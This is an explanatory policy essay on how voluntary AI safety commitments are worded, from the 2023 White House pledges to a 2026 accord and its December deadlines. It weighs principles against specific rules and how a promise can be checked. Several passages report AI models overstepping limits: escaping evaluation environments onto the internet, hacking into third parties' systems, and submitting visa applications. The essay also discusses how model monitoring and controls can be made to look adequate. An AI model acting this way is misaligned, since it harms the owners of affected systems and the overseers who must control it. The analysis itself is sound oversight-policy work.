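# General principles and measurable terms in voluntary AI commitments

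## What voluntary AI commitments are and how their wording varies

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise by an AI company to act in a certain way, which the law does not require it to make. Most of the companies involved develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They promise, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or publish an account of what it can and cannot do. A company may make the promise in its own policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, or sign a shared text brokered by a government or an international summit. Either way, governments, customers, investors and the company's own staff can hold the company to its promise if they can tell whether it kept it.

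How easily outsiders can check a voluntary AI commitment depends largely on its wording. The eight pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) range from broad to specific. In one, companies undertook to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems"; in another, to publish a report on every significant new model. Anyone can look for the report, but it would be close to impossible to show that a company had failed to prioritise research. Broad wording still has advantages, because it can outlast a change in technology and companies with quite different products can agree to it.

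### The main commitments since 2023

- In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight White House pledges on safety, security and trust, and eight more companies joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.
- In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.
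- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each was to publish a frontier safety framework, its own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.
- In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign as a way of showing that they meet duties the EU's AI Act already puts on them.
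- In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, thirteen developers promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*.
- On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

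The accord of September 2026 was published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the president's preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses that title, while other coverage calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

### Why governments ask for promises

AI changes while lawmakers debate binding rules. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding requirements to be slow in coming and thought the 2023 pledges provided some accountability in the meantime.

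*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which the policy writer Peter Wildeford wrote at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, makes a case for voluntary commitments. Wildeford argues that lawmakers who regulate before harm occurs have to guess at both the danger and the remedy, and a bad guess can do harm. His example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects that an environmental law ought to help. If companies have already tried a practice, lawmakers have evidence that a rule based on it will work. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and these later became the foundation of federal regulation. Companies also face an unspoken threat, since publicly backsliding on a commitment invites anger and then legislation.

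Wildeford acknowledges that voluntary commitments have weaknesses. A company can withdraw at any time. Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. A developer that keeps its word also loses time and money compared with rivals that don't. Aviation had decades to turn its practices into law, and AI may not have that long.

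The argument that voluntary commitments can serve as a trial run for legislation also depends on their wording, because a trial is useful to lawmakers only if someone can determine the result. If seven companies promise to "prioritize" something and three years later nobody can tell which of them did, lawmakers have learned little about whether to require it.

The companies intended their 2023 pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described the pledges as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The September 2026 accord is less closely tied to future law. In the text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories say only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers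 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls this accord a stopgap too, but because the president opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advance and a lack of consensus had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

A government may ask for voluntary commitments because it plans to legislate later or because it would rather not legislate at all. The wording of the commitments matters more when no law is planned to fill the gaps they leave.

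### Generality, burden and bindingness

Voluntary AI commitments vary on at least three scales, and a commitment can rank high on one and low on another. People often call commitments "soft", "flexible" or "light-touch" as if these words described one property.

Voluntary AI commitments vary in how general their wording is. A principle states an aim, such as "robust internal controls", and people decide what it means case by case. A specific requirement states in advance what the company must do, so a reader can check compliance without much judgement. Legal theorists call principles "standards" and specific requirements "rules", but "standard" can be confusing here because the field also has many technical standards.

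A commitment's burden is how much it requires of the company. A light-touch commitment imposes few duties, little paperwork and few penalties, but it can still be worded precisely.

Bindingness is what happens to a company that breaks its word: nothing, embarrassment, a lawsuit, a fine.

In one of the 2023 pledges, the companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. The pledge is specific enough that a reader can check it in a few minutes by opening the programme's web page, and keeping it costs a large software company very little.

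The accord of September 2026 has the opposite combination. Its signatories commit to putting in place robust internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and to ensuring that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This commitment includes no number or named test, but a company that took it literally would have to monitor its models throughout their development and prevent a kind of failure that the industry had not managed to prevent. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

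Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, nevertheless calls the same document "deliberately light-touch". The document is short, but whether it is light depends on who decides what "robust" means. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a path toward a standard of self-regulation, with questions still open. Both can be right, because a general promise requires a great deal of a company that takes it seriously and almost nothing of one that reads it as a description of what it already does. When a promise is specific, a company can estimate before signing how much it will have to do.

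Neither American text contains an enforcement clause. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might still use its power against unfair and deceptive practices to pursue a company that broke its public pledge. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that the FTC was not on that list. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code of practice, but the legal duties behind it are mandatory.

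A commitment is measurable if an outsider can use stated facts or numbers, known as indicators, to judge whether the company is keeping it. It is enforceable if someone can impose a consequence for a breach. A commitment can have one property without the other. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the six companies promised to hire an external auditor by the 31st of that month. That promise is measurable, but it remains voluntary. The 2023 promise to prioritise research on societal risks may be enforceable without being measurable, because a regulator might have the power to punish a deceptive promise and still find no fact that would prove this one false.

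### One pledge at four levels of detail

A promise to test a model before releasing it can be worded in many ways. The top three rows of the table are based on documents from July 2023: the opening statement of the pledges, the shorter summary in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the full text of the testing pledge. The bottom row is a made-up example.

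| Level | Wording | What a reader could check | What a change in technology would make obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare aim | Companies must "make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public" | Almost nothing until harm occurs, and then only by arguing over "safe" | Very little |
| Named activity | "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" | Whether some testing took place inside and outside the company, if the company discloses it | Very little, while release remains the moment that matters |
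| Activity with scope and topics | Inside and outside experts attack every major new model above the industry frontier, with attention to weapons, cyber, tool use, self-replication and bias; the company publishes its procedures | Whether a report exists for each major release and covers each topic | The definition of the frontier; the list of topics |
| Actor, test, date and evidence | A named outside laboratory runs version 2 of a named biological-weapons test on the final model, safeguards off, and finishes 30 days before release; the company publishes the laboratory's full report on release day | Who tested, with what, by when, and what they found | The test, once every model scores near the top; the 30 days, if companies start to release models every few weeks |

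Each row of the table gives readers more to check than the row above, but technical change can also make its wording outdated more easily. This soon happened to the 2023 scope clause, which limited the testing pledge to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the systems a model had to surpass. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models was notable at the time. But the clause doesn't fix a date for "current". If it means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every serious language model of 2026, including small and cheap ones. If it means the day of release, the pledge doesn't cover a company's new model when a rival's is more powerful.

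General wording is less durable than it looks, though. Commitments that state only an aim and those that name an activity are both written as if danger begins when the public gets the model. In the incidents that preceded the 2026 accord, models did damage before then. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from an evaluation environment onto the internet and into third parties' systems without authorisation. A company could test a model before release, exactly as promised, and have the accident during the test. The accord's phrase "during training and deployment" covers such accidents, which the older wording misses despite its breadth.

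No pledge in the table requires a company to act on its test results. Even the bottom row obliges the company only to run the test and publish the report, so it could publish an alarming result and release the model the same day. To prevent this, the pledge would need a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the company must do something further. Tim Fist, a technology and national security fellow, made a related point in comments that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published three days after the first White House pledges. He said that doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk, above all in security. A company could, for example, meet a measurable pledge by running an easy test on a fixed date.

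Most commitments now in force resemble those in the upper rows. Few people would want all of them rewritten in the style of the last row, because such wording might be out of date within a year and some companies would decline to sign it. In intermediate designs, a company can keep a broad aim and attach dates to it, set its own thresholds, answer a standard questionnaire, or submit to outside scoring or audit. The questions are whether any of these designs can make a broad promise checkable, how much paperwork and upkeep each requires, and how many companies would reject it.

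## What general and specific wording each cost

Drafters can work out in advance what a commitment requires in practice and write a specific requirement, or they can write a principle and leave that work to the people who apply it. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares the costs of these two choices in law, and much of its reasoning also applies to companies' voluntary commitments.

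Specific requirements usually take more work to write, because the drafters have to investigate situations before they arise. Principles are easier to write, but they usually take more work each time someone has to decide how to act under them, and again when an adjudicator judges what that person did. Writing a specific requirement therefore makes sense for a question that comes up every week, but the effort may be wasted on one that comes up once in ten years, in a form that nobody foresaw.

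### An illustrative calculation

Suppose several companies want to promise to test their models before release. The numbers here are invented and the units arbitrary. Drafting a specific requirement costs 100, and drafting a principle costs 20. Each use of the wording to decide what a particular release requires costs 1 with the specific requirement and 5 with the principle. After *n* uses, the specific requirement has cost 100 + *n* and the principle 20 + 5*n*, so the totals are equal at 20 uses.

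| Illustrative case | Uses | Specific requirement | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even point | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Six companies with four releases each | 24 | 124 | 140 |
| The same, but the drafters must rewrite the specific requirement once | 24 | 224 | 140 |
| The same rewrite, and three outsiders also judge every release | 96 | 296 | 500 |

Six companies with four releases each make 24 uses, so the specific requirement is slightly cheaper than the general principle. One rewrite moves the break-even point from 20 uses to 45, which makes the general principle cheaper. Mueller and Yoo (2025) add in *Taking Standards Seriously* that detailed AI specifications are harder for a central body to maintain. Rewriting a shared promise may cost more than the table shows, because every signatory has to agree to the new text.

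The last row covers people outside the companies. A customer, a journalist and a research group checking whether a company kept its promise must each interpret the wording too. Here, outsiders bear 360 of the principle's 500 units and 72 of the specific requirement's 296. A company that counts only its own costs may therefore prefer a principle even when a specific requirement would have a lower total cost for companies and outsiders combined.

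Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. What a principle requires may not be decided until after they have acted. If a company has a release next week but would need a month to find out what "robust" testing means, it may guess.

### When precise wording misses its purpose

A specific requirement can also be over-inclusive, applying where it serves no purpose, or under-inclusive, failing to cover something it should. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), a study of nursing-home inspection, describes an over-inclusive rule in Chicago that prohibited a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. An inspector found two residents in breach, but neither could use the toilet and a move would have upset them both. He let it pass and warned the managers that a colleague might enforce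 the rule.

A promise to run a biological-weapons test on every new AI model could require pointless tests and miss useful ones. The company would have to test a model that only transcribes speech, but not an old model it had just connected to laboratory software, even though that connection might create the danger the drafters had in mind.

Drafters can correct such errors by adding exceptions and extra cases. Kaplow therefore treats a law's complexity as separate from whether its content is decided before or after people act. A long specific requirement may fit its purpose better than a short one, but it takes more work to write and read. A principle can avoid both kinds of error, but only if the person applying it makes the effort to examine the details of the case.

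Companies can also exploit gaps in specific wording. The developer with the old model could truthfully say that it had released nothing new. Scholars of regulation call it "creative compliance" when a firm keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Some regulators have turned to principles partly in the hope of preventing this.

### Why a principle needs an interpreter

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was a prominent advocate of principles-based regulation. Its eleven general principles for firms included integrity and due skill, care and diligence. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, by the legal scholar Julia Black (2008), sets out the FSA's reasons. The FSA thought that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from mis-selling financial products, and that long rulebooks encouraged firms to follow the letter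 of the rules at the expense of their spirit. It expected regulation focused on outcomes to adapt better to a changing market, and it thought senior managers and small firms would find principles easier to follow than detailed rules.

Even so, the FSA's handbook ran to several thousand pages. Black argues that some areas need detailed rules as well as principles, and that principles are needed to stop firms from exploiting gaps in the rules.

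A later article, Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), distinguishes what a rulebook looks like from how a regulator works. A regulator can apply a detailed rulebook flexibly, or turn a set of principles into a box-ticking exercise. Where principles guide regulation in practice, regulators and firms repeatedly discuss what a principle means for particular cases. Even a reading that suits them both has to serve the principle's purpose. If they disagree, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court makes the final decision.

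This exposes firms to what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk that the final arbiter will disagree with a firm's own judgement about what a principle requires. A regulator can reduce the risk by publishing guidance, or by being lenient with firms that took proper care. The FSA cut its rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an outside body. It also offered to confirm guidance written by industry groups. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could use it as a defence, and the FSA promised not to hold departures from it against firms. If a regulator instead punishes every minor breach, firms demand precise rules to protect themselves, and the principles turn into detailed requirements.

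The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of this approach, which critics now saw as light-touch regulation that had trusted firms too much. The FSA began to call itself "outcomes-focused", but it kept all eleven principles and changed what it expected of its supervisors. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, wanted them to be braver and more intrusive. Black adds that detailed rules did not perform particularly well in the crisis either.

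Black warned before the worst of the crisis that principles would work only under demanding conditions. Regulators and firms have to deal closely with and trust each other, firms have to want to do more than the minimum, and enforcement has to be predictable. Principles can help build trust, but Black argues that they cannot work unless some trust already exists. Uncertainty can also make firms more cautious than the regulator intended, which wastes the flexibility principles were supposed to provide.

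Voluntary AI commitments often have no regulator to interpret them. Under the White House accord of September 2026, for example, each signatory can decide for itself which internal controls count as "robust". Suppose one company has software check a sample of its model's actions, while another has staff review every attempt by a model to reach an outside system. Both can say they have kept the promise. In finance, someone with authority could eventually settle such a disagreement, and the answer would guide other firms. Nobody has that authority over the signatories, so the principle may never acquire a settled meaning.

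Without an interpreter, every reader of the principle starts afresh, so each use costs 5 in the illustrative calculation. If an interpreter published an answer that everyone accepted, later readers could look it up, and their cost might fall close to the specific requirement's 1. A signatory also faces little risk in choosing its own reading, since no official can rule it wrong. That makes excessive caution less likely and backsliding more likely. And because the company knows better than its critics what a stricter reading would cost, they will find it hard to check a claim that the stricter reading is too expensive.

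Someone other than a regulator could interpret vague commitments. Outside groups that score AI companies, for example, have to decide what a vague promise means before awarding points, although no company has to accept their reading. Mueller and Yoo would give much of this work to the private organisations that write technical standards, whose members often include companies, academics and civil society groups. They argue that abstract principles such as fairness and accountability give developers little practical guidance, and that these organisations can fill in the detail faster than legislators can. They also acknowledge that companies need not adopt the resulting standards and that industry may capture the process.

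### Agreement between nursing-home inspectors

The case for specific wording depends partly on the belief that two people will judge a precise requirement alike and a vague one differently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who studied this in nursing homes, initially shared that belief.

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad principles for nursing homes, called "outcome standards". They included respecting residents' dignity and providing a homelike environment. Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements". The United States, by contrast, had repeatedly replaced broad requirements with several narrow ones, because nursing-home operators complained of inconsistent judgements, consumer groups thought vague wording unenforceable, and scientists wanted tighter definitions. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements, and with state rules included, most American inspectors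 had over a thousand to check.

The Australian study used a quota sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse assessed each home at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. Without discussing their views, the nurse and the team each rated all 31 principles as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They then compared their ratings and could change them.

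The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, was 0.93 before the two sides conferred and 0.96 afterwards. The researchers had expected little consistency on the homelike environment, but the two sides gave the same rating in 88% of homes before conferring and in 94% afterwards. This agreement was not merely the result of nearly every home passing, since fewer than half the ratings were "met" on 12 of the 31 principles.

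The American studies instead measured how many of the recorded faults at a home were found by both teams. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on 8% of the 437 faults they found between them. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first and cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited. In New York and Massachusetts, where both teams were in each home at the same time, the overlap was 58% across 13 homes.

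These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian 0.93, because two inspectors can give a home the same total score while faulting it on different points, and the American measure does not count agreement on requirements that both teams judged satisfied. Delays between visits may also explain some of the disagreement. An early Wisconsin project is somewhat more comparable. Five pairs of professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. Their ratings had no statistically significant relationship with the number of faults that government inspectors had recorded at the same homes.

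Braithwaite and Braithwaite also drew their explanation from watching more than a hundred inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of requirements in mind, so they formed a general view of what was wrong with a home and then looked for a numbered requirement to record it under. They marked most of the others as met, often without collecting any evidence. What they noticed depended partly on who was on the team, since pharmacists tended to find pharmacy problems and nurses tended to find nursing problems. Lawmakers had added detail to limit the inspectors' discretion, but it gave them more, because they could choose which of many requirements to cite.

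An Australian team could discuss all 31 principles one by one. It listed the evidence for and against each and had to explain its ratings to the nursing home's managers. The managers also knew what to expect, since 93% of nursing directors had attended a course on the principles.

The researchers partly credit Australia's lack of fixed inspection procedures. An American home whose inspectors counted attendance at activities could improve its figures by wheeling in sleeping residents. Australian inspectors could follow up on anything that looked wrong, and they asked residents for their views. Inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food even if they disagree about whether it is good.

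The researchers accept that the study's conclusion may be wrong. All the samples were small. The Australian results show agreement only within each state, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states. Inspectors can also agree and both be mistaken. American inspectors systematically checked how homes gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the initial Australian visits consistently missed.

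Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that more detail always improves reliability. One precise requirement may be easy to check, but inspectors given a code with hundreds must choose which to take seriously. Drafters of an AI commitment could respond by keeping the list short and having assessors record their evidence on every item. The study gives much less support to vague promises that nobody inspects, because the Australian principles came with trained inspectors who entered the homes and had to defend their ratings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that broad wording leads to "unchecked domination" unless the people involved have some commitment to reaching a common view.

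The comparison with AI has other limits. Nursing-home residents can tell an inspector about bad food or rough treatment, but AI assessors cannot interview victims of a disaster that has not happened. Outsiders who assess an AI company often have to rely on what it publishes. A dangerous ability in a model may also be more like a medication error than an unwelcoming sitting room, because two assessors who look only at the surface will both miss it. Finding it may take a detailed technical test, even if such tests make assessors agree less often.

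### When frontier AI rules should be specific

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with principles for frontier AI and probably make them more specific over time. Regulators would require developers to follow principles for safe development, with specific rules from the start where these are already possible. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor compliance, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The proposal is for law, and a voluntary commitment that consists only of principles leaves out the oversight and the expertise, which are the expensive parts.

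The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these do not hold. One assumption is that people understand the risks poorly and that the risks change quickly. That assumption still looks right in late 2026, given the recent cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

Some safety practices are now more mature than others. Past incidents show that developers have not yet mastered containing models, so a specific requirement might lock in a method that does not work. Developers are much more familiar with publishing a safety report for each major model, which companies first promised to do in 2023. A commitment could therefore state exactly what such a report must contain and when it is due, while still using a general principle for containment.

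Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices, and that their interests differ from the public's. Both assumptions are plausible today. Developers see their models first and employ many of the people who understand them, but they also compete with each other, which may tempt them to accept weaker safeguards. A company may therefore be well placed to design a safeguard but not to decide whether it is good enough.

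Another assumption is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what regulators want. Google, Meta and Nvidia can afford the lawyers and safety staff, but it is less clear that a small developer can. The FSA thought small firms would find principles easier to understand, but by Kaplow's reasoning, principles may cost them more to apply.

The last two assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that they are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These assumptions are partly in tension, because a regulator that cannot see what happens inside a company will also struggle to judge its practices. By 2024 the UK had an AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the EU had its AI Office, so some governments have started to build the necessary expertise. However, the signatories of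 the September 2026 accord have the freedom that Schuett and colleagues would give developers, but not the close supervision they intended to go with it.

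## Turning a principle into steps that can be checked

When no regulator stands behind a principle, its drafters can still break it into steps that outsiders can check. The wording of a checkable step answers six questions:

1. Who acts? Readers can hold a named company, team or committee to its task. "The industry will share information" gives the task to nobody.
2. What do they do? "Hire", "test" and "publish" describe acts that either happened or did not. "Support" and "prioritise" could describe almost anything.
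3. To which models? A large developer has many models besides its best-known one, including old versions, small versions and versions it has not released.
4. By when? Without a date, a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on it.
5. Judged against what? Readers need a yardstick, such as a published standard, a number or last year's result.
6. Shown to whom? If only the company's directors see the evidence, only they can do the checking.

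A company can use any unanswered question as an excuse. It can say that the job belonged to someone else, that the promise did not cover this model, that the result was good enough by its own measure, or that the evidence is confidential. The questions test only whether a promise can be checked, so a company could answer all six and still promise something trivial.

### The four layers of the White House accord

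The White House accord of September 2026 is very short. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts it at under 400 words, with four substantive points. These are the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". According to webindia123, each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to do the following:

- Put in place "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
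- Empower an internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- Partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- Designate an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

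The layers of review provide several chances to find a fault. Staff who run a weak control may not notice or admit that it is weak, but a separate team also checks it, then an outsider does, and the directors hear from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and write updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They evidently expected to add detail later, but the accord sets no date for the first meeting or the first standard.

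### What the accord left open

The accord is clearest about who acts, because it gives separate jobs to a team, an auditor and a board committee. However, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the December deadlines name SpaceX instead. For this signatory, the board committee may therefore have to come from SpaceX's directors.

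Some of the accord's verbs describe acts that an outsider could confirm, such as designating a board committee. "Empower" is much harder to check. Outsiders can find out fairly easily whether a company has a safety team, but it is very hard for them to find out whether anyone listens to it. On the day of the signing, as Duball recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. Months later, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was hacked. If the report is right, OpenAI already had staff who could see the risk but could not get the company to act.

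The accord covers "frontier models" without defining them, which was also a problem with the 2023 testing pledge. Nvidia, for example, which is best known for its chips, could say that it has very little to monitor because none of its own models is at the frontier.

None of the four layers had a date when the companies signed.

The accord's test is whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one company means to check one in every thousand of its model's actions, and its software does exactly that. Its auditor could truthfully report that the controls work as intended. A second company that means to check every action but manages only 99% would fail the test, although it checks a far larger share of its model's actions.

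The ban on hacking "in unintended ways" has a similar difficulty, because the accord doesn't say whose intentions count. If a customer tells a model to break into a hospital's network, the customer intends the break-in but the developer and the hospital do not. Other cases may not involve hacking. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. If the model only filled in a public web form, it didn't break into anything, but few people would call that an intended use of the form.

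Finally, the accord specifies little about who can see the evidence. The board committee receives reports, but the accord mentions no document that customers or the public could read, even though the four layers are meant to give them confidence too. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies apparently need not publish the evaluators' findings and can choose the evaluators themselves.

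### The deadlines agreed in December

On 4 October, five days after the signing, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to Gold, the visa incident prompted the task force's first action. By the middle of the month, the task force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

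The task force met the six signatories on 3 December, 65 days after they had signed the accord. That evening the White House published five dated commitments on a social media account. Stan lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety.
- By 31 December 2026, hire an external auditor.
- By 31 December 2026, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
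- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, aim to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is complying.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which described the task force's deadlines as covering "four central goals" of the accord. The four goals comprise five items because internal controls have two, the roadmap and the minimum standards. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

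| Question | Accord, 29 September 2026 | Deadlines, 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each company, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | The same groups |
| What do they do? | Monitor, empower, partner, assess, oversee, fix | Form a team, hire an auditor, announce a roadmap, adopt minimum standards, aim to hold a meeting |
| To which models? | "Frontier models", with no definition | No definition |
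| By when? | No dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027; no date for the auditor to finish |
| Judged against what? | Whether controls work "as intended" | Minimum standards that each company writes for itself |
| Shown to whom? | The board committee | The roadmap to the public, by implication; the board committee reviews compliance; nothing on who sees the rest |

The dates are the biggest improvement. In October, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, and nobody could have called that a breach. If it still has no auditor on 1 January, it has missed a deadline it agreed to.

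The December wording also uses plainer verbs, although some of them require less. Under the accord, companies were to empower a team to check the controls, while the December commitment is to form a team that monitors model safety. A company could meet that commitment by giving a few existing staff a new title. Companies also commit only to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, so a company that holds none can say that it tried.

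Only the roadmap comes with a promise to announce anything. An outsider can confirm that a company has hired an auditor if the company or the auditor announces it, but the commitment doesn't require either to do so. The same is true of the internal team and the minimum standards. Each company could easily fix this by publishing a page on 1 January that names its auditor and the head of its team and links to its roadmap.

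The order of the deadlines causes a further problem. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have no agreed standards to audit against. The target date for the board committee's meeting is also the deadline for the standards, so if a company uses all the time it has, its directors will review compliance with standards it has only just adopted. They could check that the team, auditor and standards exist, but they would have no record of how well the standards work.

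In a first round, an auditor may have to start before the standards are final. An early start has some advantages, since the auditor can tell the company if a draft is too vague to test. But the more the auditor helps to write the standards, the less independent its later judgement of them becomes.

By 6 December none of the deadlines had arrived, so nobody could yet say which companies had kept to them.

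### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

People who evaluate public programmes often separate inputs, outputs and outcomes. An input is what an organisation puts into a task, such as staff, money or a contract with an auditor. An output is what the work produces, such as an audit report or a list of faults. An outcome is the change that people wanted, which here would include fewer unauthorised intrusions by AI models into other people's systems.

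The December deadlines are nearly all about inputs. The table pairs each one with an output that a later round of commitments could require.

| Layer | Step with a deadline | Possible output, with no deadline so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap announced; minimum standards in place | A count of the model actions that the controls checked and the alerts they raised |
| Internal team | Team formed | A list of faults in the controls, with the time the company took to fix each one |
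| External auditor | Auditor hired | A finished audit report |
| Board committee | Meeting held, if the company achieves its aim | A record of what the directors told the company to change |

The roadmap and the standards are harder to classify because both are documents that somebody has to produce, which makes them outputs of planning. But a roadmap describes what a company intends to do about its models, and neither document would contain evidence of how the models behaved.

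The September accord promises an outcome, because its clause on hacking, taken literally, allows no unintended intrusions. The companies attached no date, definition or method of counting to this promise, and none of the five December commitments repeats it. Between September and December, the signatories made the inputs measurable but did not change this promise, which was their most ambitious.

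Companies can promise inputs more easily than outcomes because they control the inputs. A company can sign a contract with an auditor by the end of the month, but it can't be sure that a model with many thousands of users will never do something unexpected. Outsiders should check inputs early because outcomes can take a long time to appear. If a company has not hired an auditor by February, they can already tell that it will not have an audit report in March.

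Still, an input leads to an outcome only if everything in between works. The auditor has to look in the right place, find the weakness and report it clearly, and then the company has to fix it before a model exploits it. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that the audit is the strongest weapon in the accord but will not stop such incidents. At OpenAI, the last step reportedly failed. Basu, citing the same New York Times report, writes that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings were outputs that apparently did not produce the outcome.

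### Why intrusions are hard to count

The number of intrusions that a company reports depends on how hard it looks as well as on how its models behave. Better monitoring, which the accord also requires, tends to push the number up. A promise to reduce intrusions and publish the number every year would therefore not be enough, although the incident reports that the task force demands could supply some of the data.

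The figures below are invented. In the second year the company's models do twice as much work and cause half as many intrusions, while the company becomes much better at noticing them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the models carried out | 1 million | 2 million |
| Intrusions that happened | 20 | 10 |
| Share the company noticed | 20% | 80% |
| Intrusions the company reported | 4 | 8 |
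| Reported intrusions per million tasks | 4 | 4 |
| Actual intrusions per million tasks | 20 | 5 |

Suppose a company's models do twice as much work as before and commit a quarter as many intrusions per unit of work, while better monitoring catches four times the share of intrusions. The number of reported intrusions doubles, and the number per unit of work stays the same. The models have become four times safer by this measure, but the public sees only the reports, so the company looks either worse or no better. If the company had promised to halve its reported intrusions, it would have kept that promise had it not improved its monitoring.

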